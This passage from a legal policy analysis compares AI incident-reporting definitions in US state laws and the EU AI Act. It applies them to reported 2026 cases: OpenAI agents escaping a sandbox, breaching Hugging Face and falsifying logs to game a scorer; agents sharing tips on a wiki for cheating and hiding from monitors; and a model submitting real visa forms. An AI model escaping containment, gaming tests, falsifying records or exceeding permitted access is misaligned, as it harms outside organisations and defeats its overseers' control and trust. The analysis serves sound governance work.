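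Illinois uses the same two definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the state's exclusions match those of the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly followed New York in requiring developers to report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. It followed California in encouraging, but not requiring, developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, a provision New York's law lacks.

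The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the shared definitions and duties form a coherent compliance regime. A developer can use one internal procedure to classify incidents for all three states. But an event missing from California's list is also missing from the other two, so those states' laws add little protection against gaps in California's.

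### The broader definitions that lawmakers dropped

Earlier bills would have required reports at a much earlier stage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, used the term "artificial intelligence safety incident". This meant an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through any of four events:

- a model autonomously does something other than what a user requested;
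- someone steals, leaks, maliciously uses or gains unauthorised access to the weights, or the weights "escape";
- technical or administrative controls critically fail;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

A developer would have had to show only that the risk had increased, and the definition had no exception for testing. The theft of a leading model's weights would almost certainly have qualified as an incident on the day it happened.

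SB 1047's "critical harm" was also broader than today's catastrophic risk. It covered mass casualties, without giving a number, and set a $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and certain crimes. It included a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, even if the model only gave a human precise instructions for them. For other crimes, the model had to act with "limited" human oversight, which is easier to prove than "no meaningful" oversight. The bill also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The power-grid attack by a criminal gang would easily have met this definition if it killed many people.

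New York's legislature passed a similar definition in June 2025. Under that version of the RAISE Act, an event could be a "safety incident" if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed breaches by outside attackers and alarming behaviour by models as possible examples.

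An earlier draft of SB 53 defined critical safety incidents more broadly than the final law. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed a draft that counted any unauthorised access to model weights, with no need to show harm or increased risk. Loss of control counted if it damaged property. Deception of the developer counted without any link to catastrophic risk, although the draft already had an exception for tests designed to elicit it. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, also agreed to add a fifth kind of incident, in which a model first reaches a danger threshold set in the developer's own safety protocol. The state would then have learned about a dangerous new ability before anyone could misuse it, but the final law does not include this kind of incident.

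| Definition | Trigger | Harm required | Link to catastrophic risk or critical harm | Events in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted in California, New York and Illinois | Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of weights | Death or bodily injury | None | No exception |
| | A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes; on the strict reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The harm must result from the risk | No exception |
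| | Loss of control | Death or bodily injury | None | No exception |
| | Deception of the developer | None | Must demonstrate materially increased risk | Excluded if the test was designed to elicit it |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft (dropped) | Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of weights | None | None | No exception |
| | Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or property damage | None | No exception |
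| | Deception of the developer | None | None | Excluded if the test was designed to elicit it |
| | Model first reaches a danger threshold (committee amendment) | None | The developer's own threshold | No exception |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, theft or escape of weights, failure of controls, unauthorised harmful use | None | Must demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | No exception |
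| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (replaced) | Events such as outside breaches or alarming model behaviour | None | Evidence of increased risk of critical harm | No exception |

The committee's amendments widened SB 53 in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people in the July draft to more than 50. This makes little difference to reporting, because very few events would fall between the two numbers. The new condition that a theft of weights must injure someone to count as an incident matters far more.

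### Why the definitions became narrower

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on the grounds that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. These objections had little to do with incidents, though he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts he convened after the veto, recommended that developers be required to report adverse events. It noted that in other fields, governments collect reports of near misses and equipment malfunctions as well as injuries.

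Industry groups pushed for a narrower definition. In letters that the committee reproduced in July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations called the definitions vague and contradictory and asked lawmakers to "eliminate vague triggers". They objected that ordinary software can already "assist in a cyberattack", and wanted the bill to focus on the additional dangers that advanced AI creates. They also argued that a developer cannot feasibly report incidents in products it does not control. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, warned that companies could face investigation over "assumptions about what a model might enable" rather than what it had demonstrably done.

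Supporters thought the July list was already narrow. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the list "tightly defined" and said that companies were managing these risks without any duty to tell the public or report serious incidents. The group also wanted the law to produce more evidence about dangers such as AI-enabled hacking and loss of control, for which the experts' report had found "unclear but growing evidence". A definition that requires an injury is poorly suited to that aim, because it produces evidence only after someone has been hurt.

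By September, according to the committee's second analysis, lawmakers had narrowed the bill in many ways "to address opposition concerns", and had limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Anthropic supported the narrowed bill and praised it for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The trade associations still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. They wanted more time to investigate incidents and clearer limits on responsibility for models that other companies had modified.

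The complaint about vagueness is convincing for parts of SB 1047. Models often do things that users did not ask for, such as editing an extra file, and a developer could dispute which of these demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties. But the complaint is weak for theft of weights, because a company can usually establish whether someone has copied its files. It is much harder to establish whether the copy later injured someone. Lawmakers therefore replaced one of the clearest triggers in the draft with one that developers will find difficult to apply. They also kept deception, the vaguest of the four triggers, and made it depend on an estimate of catastrophic risk.

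The harm requirement also does little to help companies worried about other firms' products. Most injuries will happen outside the developer's premises, often through a system that a customer has built, so the developer needs the information that the trade associations said it lacks. By contrast, developers would usually discover a theft of weights or a deceptive model within their own company. The best argument for requiring harm is that it keeps the number of reports small and spares a state emergency office from judging every strange thing a model does. An exception for minor or quickly contained events could have achieved much of this without excluding the theft of an entire model.

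New York's main motive was consistency with California. Route Fifty reports that Governor Hochul and the legislature were deadlocked, with Hochul treating her weaker proposal as a best offer, until they agreed on a law that they would largely rewrite in California's language. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds the same pattern across the country, with the most demanding bills failing and more modest ones that match industry practice becoming law.

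## Three incidents of 2026 tested against the definitions

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing acted on outside websites and servers in ways nobody had asked for. Three of these incidents make useful test cases because they range from a break-in to a nuisance. As far as anyone knows, none injured anyone or involved the theft of a model's weights.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

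On 8 July, OpenAI started an internal test of its models' hacking ability using ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks with an automatic scorer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and had confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. Tens of thousands of agents took part, running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, and a research prototype that OpenAI has kept internal.

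OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices for two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, on terms agreed with OpenAI.

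OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents unsolvable tasks. Within hours, the agents could produce the required answers by cheating, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. The investigators concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents took control of a Hugging Face server, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events related to the intrusion. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that the company suspected a leading AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated, but could not tell whose model was responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July.

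OpenAI did not yet know it was involved when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the breach. It said so publicly on 21 July, according to the timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

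### OpenAI's agents and the German wiki

The second incident began before the first but became known later. On 24 May, OpenAI's agents started posting links on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, but the agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from 16 June, according to a timeline by Willison, a software developer. When the moderator began deleting pages again, the agents made backup copies. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July.

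The agents used the wiki to swap tips for cheating on their tasks, bypassing OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their behaviour. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. In late August, outside researchers searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents found more than 15,000 of these edits. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, and reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

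OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day but did not say when it had learned of it. The researchers think staff found out in June, because the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI viewed the site (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI called the incident a case of misalignment, in which a model fails to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases.

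The known harm is small. The agents filled a little-used website with unwanted pages, which a moderator had to delete. The researchers also found efforts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that.

### Anthropic's model and the visa forms

Anthropic disclosed the third incident in October. It had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and said the episode had never compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode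 to the government.

A victim revealed the first incident, independent researchers the second and the developer the third. Mandatory reports have played no visible part in disclosing these or other recent incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public has learned of recent incidents only from outside researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements.

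### The results, element by element

The table applies each definition to the publicly known facts. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force, so its results, like those for Illinois, show how the state would treat the same events if they happened in future.

| Rule | Element | Hugging Face | German wiki | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | Incident or malfunctioning of an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
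| | Death or serious harm to health | No | No | No |
| | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No | No | No |
| | Infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Possible, if the agents took personal data | No sign of one | No sign of one |
| | Serious harm to property or the environment | Doubtful | No | No |
| | **Serious incident?** | **Probably not** | **No** | **No** |
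| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably yes | Doubtful | No |
| | Any other listed harm | Same as Article 3(49) | No | No |
| | **Reportable?** | **Probably yes** | **Doubtful** | **No** |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Access to weights, causing death or injury | No | No | No |
| | Harm from a catastrophic risk | No | No | No |
| | Loss of control, causing death or injury | Control lost, no injury | Control arguably lost, no injury | Control arguably lost, no injury |
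| | Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Arguable | Arguable | No sign of it |
| | Outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Yes | Probably yes | Not relevant |
| | Deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Unlikely | Not relevant |
| | **Critical safety incident?** | **Probably not** | **Probably not** | **No** |

Only the voluntary Code clearly covers even the most serious of the three incidents. The results for the Hugging Face incident are also the least certain, because lawyers disagree about the EU duty and because new facts about possible deception emerged after a Californian official gave his answer.

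### Whether the EU rules covered the Hugging Face breach

Bastians and Herbosch hold that the breach was reportable under the AI Act. That is true only if the breach caused one of the four harms in Article 3(49) or the duty to report extends beyond those harms. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a narrower reading, under which the breach arguably caused none of the four.

Infringement of fundamental rights fits best of the four. The agents collected passwords, and a password linked to a named employee's account is protected personal data. But access keys often belong to machines rather than people, and the Commission's draft guidance would count only significant interference on a large scale. One of the draft's examples, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, is credit scoring that excludes people whose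 names come from certain regions, which is a much greater interference than the theft of a batch of staff passwords.

The argument from property is weaker. Hugging Face presumably spent money cleaning its servers and replacing the stolen keys. But nothing suggests that the servers became useless, as the Commission's draft would require.

That leaves a wider reading of the duty. The Commission has said in guidelines for model providers that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Fischer and Presta point out that these guidelines are not binding. Still, they show how the regulator reads the law, and a provider that ignored them would be challenging the regulator, which can fine it.

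The breach also fits the definition in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Even if "serious" excludes minor attacks, this breach would still qualify, because the agents controlled a server and held the keys to several internal systems. If the Code's five-day reporting period started when OpenAI found the evidence on 20 July, the deadline was 25 July.

A second argument for the narrower reading concerns the Act's scope rather than harm. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach therefore likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The Code also covers development, but it cannot extend the Act to models that the Act exempts.

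The exemption does not cover testing in the real world (MLex, 2026). A regulator could argue that OpenAI's test became a real-world test once the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that a real-world test is one a company plans, and that it had planned to keep this one contained. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement complicates OpenAI's defence. The unreleased prototype led the attack, but if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market in July, the exemption would not cover its part.

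The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as this testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green lawmaker who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument is persuasive as policy, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was on sale. But to accept it, a court would have to read an exemption narrowly, which the text doesn't clearly require.

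On the wording alone, the narrower reading is stronger, because Bastians and Herbosch are right only if both arguments for it fail. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the breach anyway, and the AI Office opened its investigation after judging the disclosure insufficient. The Office therefore seems to think it has authority over the incident, but it has not published a decision on whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

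### The report on the wiki

The wiki incident is a much weaker candidate for a mandatory report, and it is the one Hennis doubts OpenAI had a duty to report. He considers the four harms and finds that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account points to an infringement of rights, and agents' messages on a dormant wiki are far from serious damage to property.

The Code does not clearly help either. Anyone may edit the wiki, so most of what the agents did required no break-in. If Olejnik is right that they also tried to hack the site, a strict reader of the Code could call the attempt a cyberattack, but hardly anyone would call the result serious.

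OpenAI nevertheless filed a report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this on 7 September and warned that such reports are "not just a tick-box". He did not say when the report had arrived, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission did not name a provision requiring the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it regards the wiki's hijacking as a serious incident or merely accepted a voluntary report.

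The published accounts also conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. Regnier's confirmation that it had is better evidence because he was speaking for the institution that receives the reports. Euractiv's article is more reliable on its main subject, another incident from May. Outside researchers said that in that incident OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

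OpenAI's choices about what to report don't follow an obvious legal rule. If it had to report the wiki incident, where the known damage was tiny, it is hard to see why it didn't have to report an alleged attempt to exploit flaws in a software registry. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of Article 3(49) would have been inconsistent with OpenAI's public promise to disclose more. The wiki was also front-page news by 7 September, so OpenAI may have thought an unnecessary report was safer than another accusation of secrecy.

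The visa applications raise no comparable dispute. The model malfunctioned in the Act's sense, because it did something its operator neither intended nor expected, but it caused none of the listed harms.

### California's answer

SB 53 applies to models that a developer is still testing, so the argument about market release under the EU rules does not arise in California. But without an injury or a catastrophe, only the item on deception of the developer could apply.

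Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office also told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a break-in by a developer's own models would not meet the threshold.

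Snow spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings. Arnold and Llerena had written in July that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. By the end of August, it was clear that some had. At least 20% of the agents the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, the logs of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all on a small scale.

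It is a close question whether the agents deceived OpenAI. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about tampering concerned the automatic scorer, not human staff. SB 53 covers deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer, and the word "to" suggests that purpose matters. OpenAI could therefore argue that its agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to escape supervision.

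A prosecutor could answer that the scorer was one of OpenAI's own checks on the models, and that a false log also misleads any employee who reads it. But the scorer did not check whether the agents had used the intended method, so OpenAI could add that the agents had tried to fool a control that did not exist.

The testing exception probably would not help OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke false logs. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about the attack on a real company.

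The remaining condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the link between this incident and a future disaster weak, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries. They also note that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so greater hacking ability alone can hardly be enough to meet the condition.

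Snow's answer was probably still correct after the August findings, though much less obviously so than when he gave it. The statutory test depends on what the deception demonstrates, and the false entries were small. Most of the evidence of danger comes from the attack itself. There is still a reasonable case against his answer, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The breach involved both, and OpenAI did not notice its own part for about a week.

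His statement is also not binding. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, has announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because the bill covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The state would still have had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but it could have relied on the whole attack, not just the false logs.

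The wiki comes closer to deception of the developer in one respect. According to Nolan, the agents shared tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors, so they were apparently trying to deceive people rather than a scorer. But this doesn't show that they used the tips, and a message board for cheating on test tasks is little evidence of a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws do not cover events like these. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the wiki incident.

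Nothing suggests that the visa model deceived Anthropic, so the incident falls outside the state definition. It fits a newer federal definition much better. In October, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary guidance that defines a "super intelligence control incident". The term covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like this kind of incident. The other two incidents seem to fit as well, but the guidance creates no legal duty to report.

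### The Hugging Face breach with one fact changed

Suppose a hospital relies on a scan-reading model that runs on Hugging Face's servers. The breach takes the service down for an afternoon, a doctor sees an urgent brain scan three hours late, and the patient permanently loses some strength in her left arm. Everything else happens as it did in July.

The incident would now meet the definition in Article 3(49), because a permanent impairment is serious harm to health. The Act also covers harm caused indirectly, so the involvement of the doctor and the hospital does not change the result. OpenAI could still invoke the exemption for testing, which does not depend on harm, but a court would probably be more reluctant to accept it. Under the Code, the cyberattack was probably reportable already, and OpenAI would now have a second ground for reporting it.

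The result under SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably reverses too, because a loss of control has now caused bodily injury. The state definition does not mention indirect causes, so OpenAI could blame the hospital for having no backup. But the state laws set a lower threshold for severity. If the delay had only caused the patient to faint in the waiting room and bruise her hand, that would be a bodily injury under SB 53 but not serious harm under the AI Act.

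In the next version, nobody is hurt and the agents never leave OpenAI's network. They still exchange messages, falsify logs and break into servers they have no permission to use, but all the servers belong to OpenAI. Under the Code, the incident goes from probably reportable to doubtful. An attack on the developer's own machines could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but OpenAI could argue that its agents had merely misbehaved in a test. Under Article 3(49), the arguments about Hugging Face's passwords and property no longer apply, and the exemption for testing applies fully.

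The result under state law remains "probably not". The deception test does not require an outside victim, so OpenAI would have to ask the same questions about the false logs. It could somewhat more easily deny an increased catastrophic risk, since the agents would not have shown that they could attack another company. This version is plausible because Nolan reports a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after the period the outside investigators examined.

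Finally, suppose that in the July attack the agents had also copied the prototype's weights to a server that OpenAI does not control. Under the Code, the answer would change from "probably yes" to "yes", because the Code lists exfiltration of weights by the model itself as a reportable breach. The result under Article 3(49) would not change, since the copying alone causes none of the four harms. California's item on weights would not apply either, because nobody was injured. OpenAI might therefore not have to report the copying of its most capable model to California, although an injury as minor as a bruised hand could require a report.

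OpenAI could still have to report the incident to California under the deception test. With a copy running elsewhere, OpenAI could no longer be sure of switching the model off, and it would struggle to deny that catastrophic risk had materially increased. If the agents had falsified their logs to hide the copying from staff, the incident would probably meet every condition of the test. Copying the weights openly would not involve deception, so OpenAI would not have to report it to California until the stolen model hurt someone.

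## Near misses and events inside the developer

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the theft of a model when the stolen copy has not yet hurt anyone. Airlines and hospitals study near misses because these reveal weaknesses with much less harm than accidents do. The AI laws mostly leave near misses out. This omission matters most for events inside the developer's company, which outsiders rarely see.

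### How a near miss differs from a hazard or a bad test result

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has proposed shared definitions of AI incidents and hazards. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper defines an AI hazard almost identically, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

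The OECD classes near misses as hazards, a category that also includes standing conditions, such as a design flaw that exists for years without anything happening. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead treats near misses as incidents that happened to cause no harm. Under both definitions, a near miss requires that something has happened.

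Several other terms are easy to confuse with a near miss. The examples below all come from one imaginary hacking test.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition or event that could lead to harm | A developer tests skilled hacking agents with their refusal filters off |
| Vulnerability | A particular weakness that a person or a model could exploit | The software that separates the test from the internet has an unpatched flaw |
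| Malfunction | A failure to work as intended | An agent crashes halfway through a task |
| Bad test result | A finding about what a model can do or tends to do | The model completes 90% of the hacking tasks |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused the harm in question but did not | An agent gets through the flaw and obtains an administrator's password at a hospital before an engineer disconnects it |
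| Incident | An event that caused the harm | The agent shuts down the hospital's records and a patient dies |

A near miss can happen without a malfunction. If terrorists make a nerve agent with a model's help and the police seize the nerve agent before it is used, the model did what its users asked.

Lawmakers sometimes propose that developers report test results rather than near misses. A bill introduced in the US House in June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

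Whether an event is a near miss also depends on which harms count. The OECD counts financial harm to organisations, so the cost of cleaning up Hugging Face's servers probably makes the July breach a full AI incident. Under SB 53, the same breach is at most a near miss, because it caused neither an injury nor a catastrophe.

### Why the laws miss events inside the developer

The incident laws resemble product safety rules, which were written for cases where a product reaches the public and hurts somebody. The injured person then complains, or a doctor or journalist notices. When a model misbehaves in training or testing, the developer owns the model, the computers and the logs, and is often the only party that knows what happened.

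The EU's exemption for research and testing reflects this assumption. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) reflects it too, recommending a mandatory regime for national security threats but limiting it to incidents after deployment. This limit would have excluded the unreleased OpenAI prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

California's rules cover a developer's internal use of its models. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a report of a critical safety incident must state whether the incident was associated with internal use. But the definition of such an incident requires an injury, a catastrophe or a dangerous deception of the developer, and few internal events will meet it.

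Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Because these summaries cover what might happen, a developer could probably file an accurate one without mentioning that an agent had already tried to escape.

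This gap is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a developer's internal models are often more capable than its public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. The federal government has begun to address it with voluntary guidance that defines a control incident, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, and it covers only "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an attacker directed.

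The guidance also has a category for control near misses, which Hoefer describes as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The category can include events far removed from any harm, because a control incident itself need not harm anyone. It might cover a case where an agent found a way out of its test environment but a second barrier stopped it.

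### The argument for mandatory reports

GovAI, a research organisation, wants the law to require reports of near misses. The case for this has five steps:

1. Severe harms from frontier models are rare, so people who wait for them learn slowly and at a terrible cost.
2. Near misses often have the same causes as severe harms.
3. Near misses happen more often.
4. Reports of near misses therefore let developers and authorities fix those causes earlier.
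5. Developers will not report enough near misses unless the law obliges them to.

The claim that severe harms are rare fits the record so far. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. But the record is short and models are changing quickly, so severe harms may not stay rare.

There is also good evidence that near misses are more frequent. In 2026, besides the incidents involving Hugging Face, the German wiki and the visa forms, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Australia's Medicare system, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Mission Local reports that Meta has also disclosed unauthorised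 access by its systems. Together these events affected at least ten outside organisations. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, report that developers quickly found similar undisclosed incidents after OpenAI's breach became known, which suggests that the true number is higher.

It is harder to show that near misses and severe harms share causes, because there has been no AI catastrophe to compare them with. Experience in other industries is mixed, but a near miss is informative if it involves the mechanism that could cause the disaster. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005, earlier releases of flammable vapour from the same equipment were a much better warning than the rate of workplace injuries. Managers had taken comfort from that rate because it was low, but slips and falls have little to do with explosions.

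Several of the 2026 events do pass that test for one kind of disaster, in which an agent escapes control and attacks outside systems. We learn much less from them about terrorists who use a model to design a pathogen. The relevant near misses for that danger would be cases in which a user got dangerous help but failed for some other reason.

### What aviation's experience adds

Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. It hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

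This is a very clear case of a near miss and a disaster with the same cause. It also shows why an internal report isn't enough.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a national reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that a neutral body should receive the reports, since pilots had reason to distrust an agency that could punish them. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, with FAA funding. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in confidential accounts of things that went wrong. NASA's analysts remove names, alert the authorities to urgent dangers and put many of the reports in a public database.

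People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the fine or licence suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA had not found them in violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence.

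NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, while in most years no US airline has a fatal crash. People clearly will report their own mistakes under the right conditions. But the number of reports can't be used to work out how many accidents they prevented, and NASA warns against using the reports to measure how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report.

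Near-miss reports can help prevent accidents only if someone studies them and has the power to act. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found 85 earlier occasions, in just over three years, on which a helicopter and an airliner there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These near misses were on record, but the FAA had left the helicopter route in place.

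The NASA system is voluntary, so it does not directly support the claim that AI developers need a legal obligation to report. A pilot gains personal protection by reporting, whereas an AI company that volunteers a report currently gains little except goodwill. But US rules also require aircraft operators to report certain events immediately, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt.

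Recent behaviour suggests that AI companies should also be obliged to disclose incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, then emailed a general public inbox. Google disclosed Gemini's hacking nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked about it. Other disclosures have been fuller, but the companies decided how much to say and when.

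### Objections and replies

A large developer runs a great many agents, and many of them misbehave in small ways. If a law required a report for every false log, and agents falsified their logs at the 7% rate seen in the Hugging Face breach, a single test with 20,000 agents would produce 1,400 reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that broad definitions could produce so many reports that the important ones are hard to find. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

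This is a good argument against a broad definition, but a narrow definition could exclude trivial misbehaviour and let developers combine related events. NASA also handles far more reports than a handful of AI companies would file. But the Forum is right that a duty to report does not by itself create the capacity to respond, and California's emergency office would still need analysts who understand AI.

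A duty to report could also make companies less candid. Hoefer points out that a frank account of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Lawyers might edit reports until they contained nothing useful, and engineers might stop writing down their suspicions. Having to report everything it finds also gives a company a reason not to look very hard for problems.

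I find that last risk more serious than the flood of reports, and aviation's immunity rule is only a partial answer to it.

A regulator can promise not to punish a company for an honest report, but this would not necessarily stop injured people from suing. A legal duty to monitor models would help more, because a company could then face legal consequences for failing to monitor them.

Reports could also leak, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped might show the next attacker what to do or reveal an unreleased model to rivals. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and directs officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity before they pass reports on, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Removing names would protect AI companies much less than it protects pilots, since readers could often guess which of a few developers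 had filed a report. Developers could reasonably leave exploitable details out of the written report and show them to officials in person.

The last objection is that good testers try hard to make a model lie, steal or sabotage, so a law that counted each success in a staged test as a near miss would penalise careful testing. But a simulated attack on a simulated hospital is only a test result, because it endangers nobody. A test becomes a near miss when the model affects something the testers had not agreed to put at risk, as OpenAI's agents did when they reached Hugging Face.

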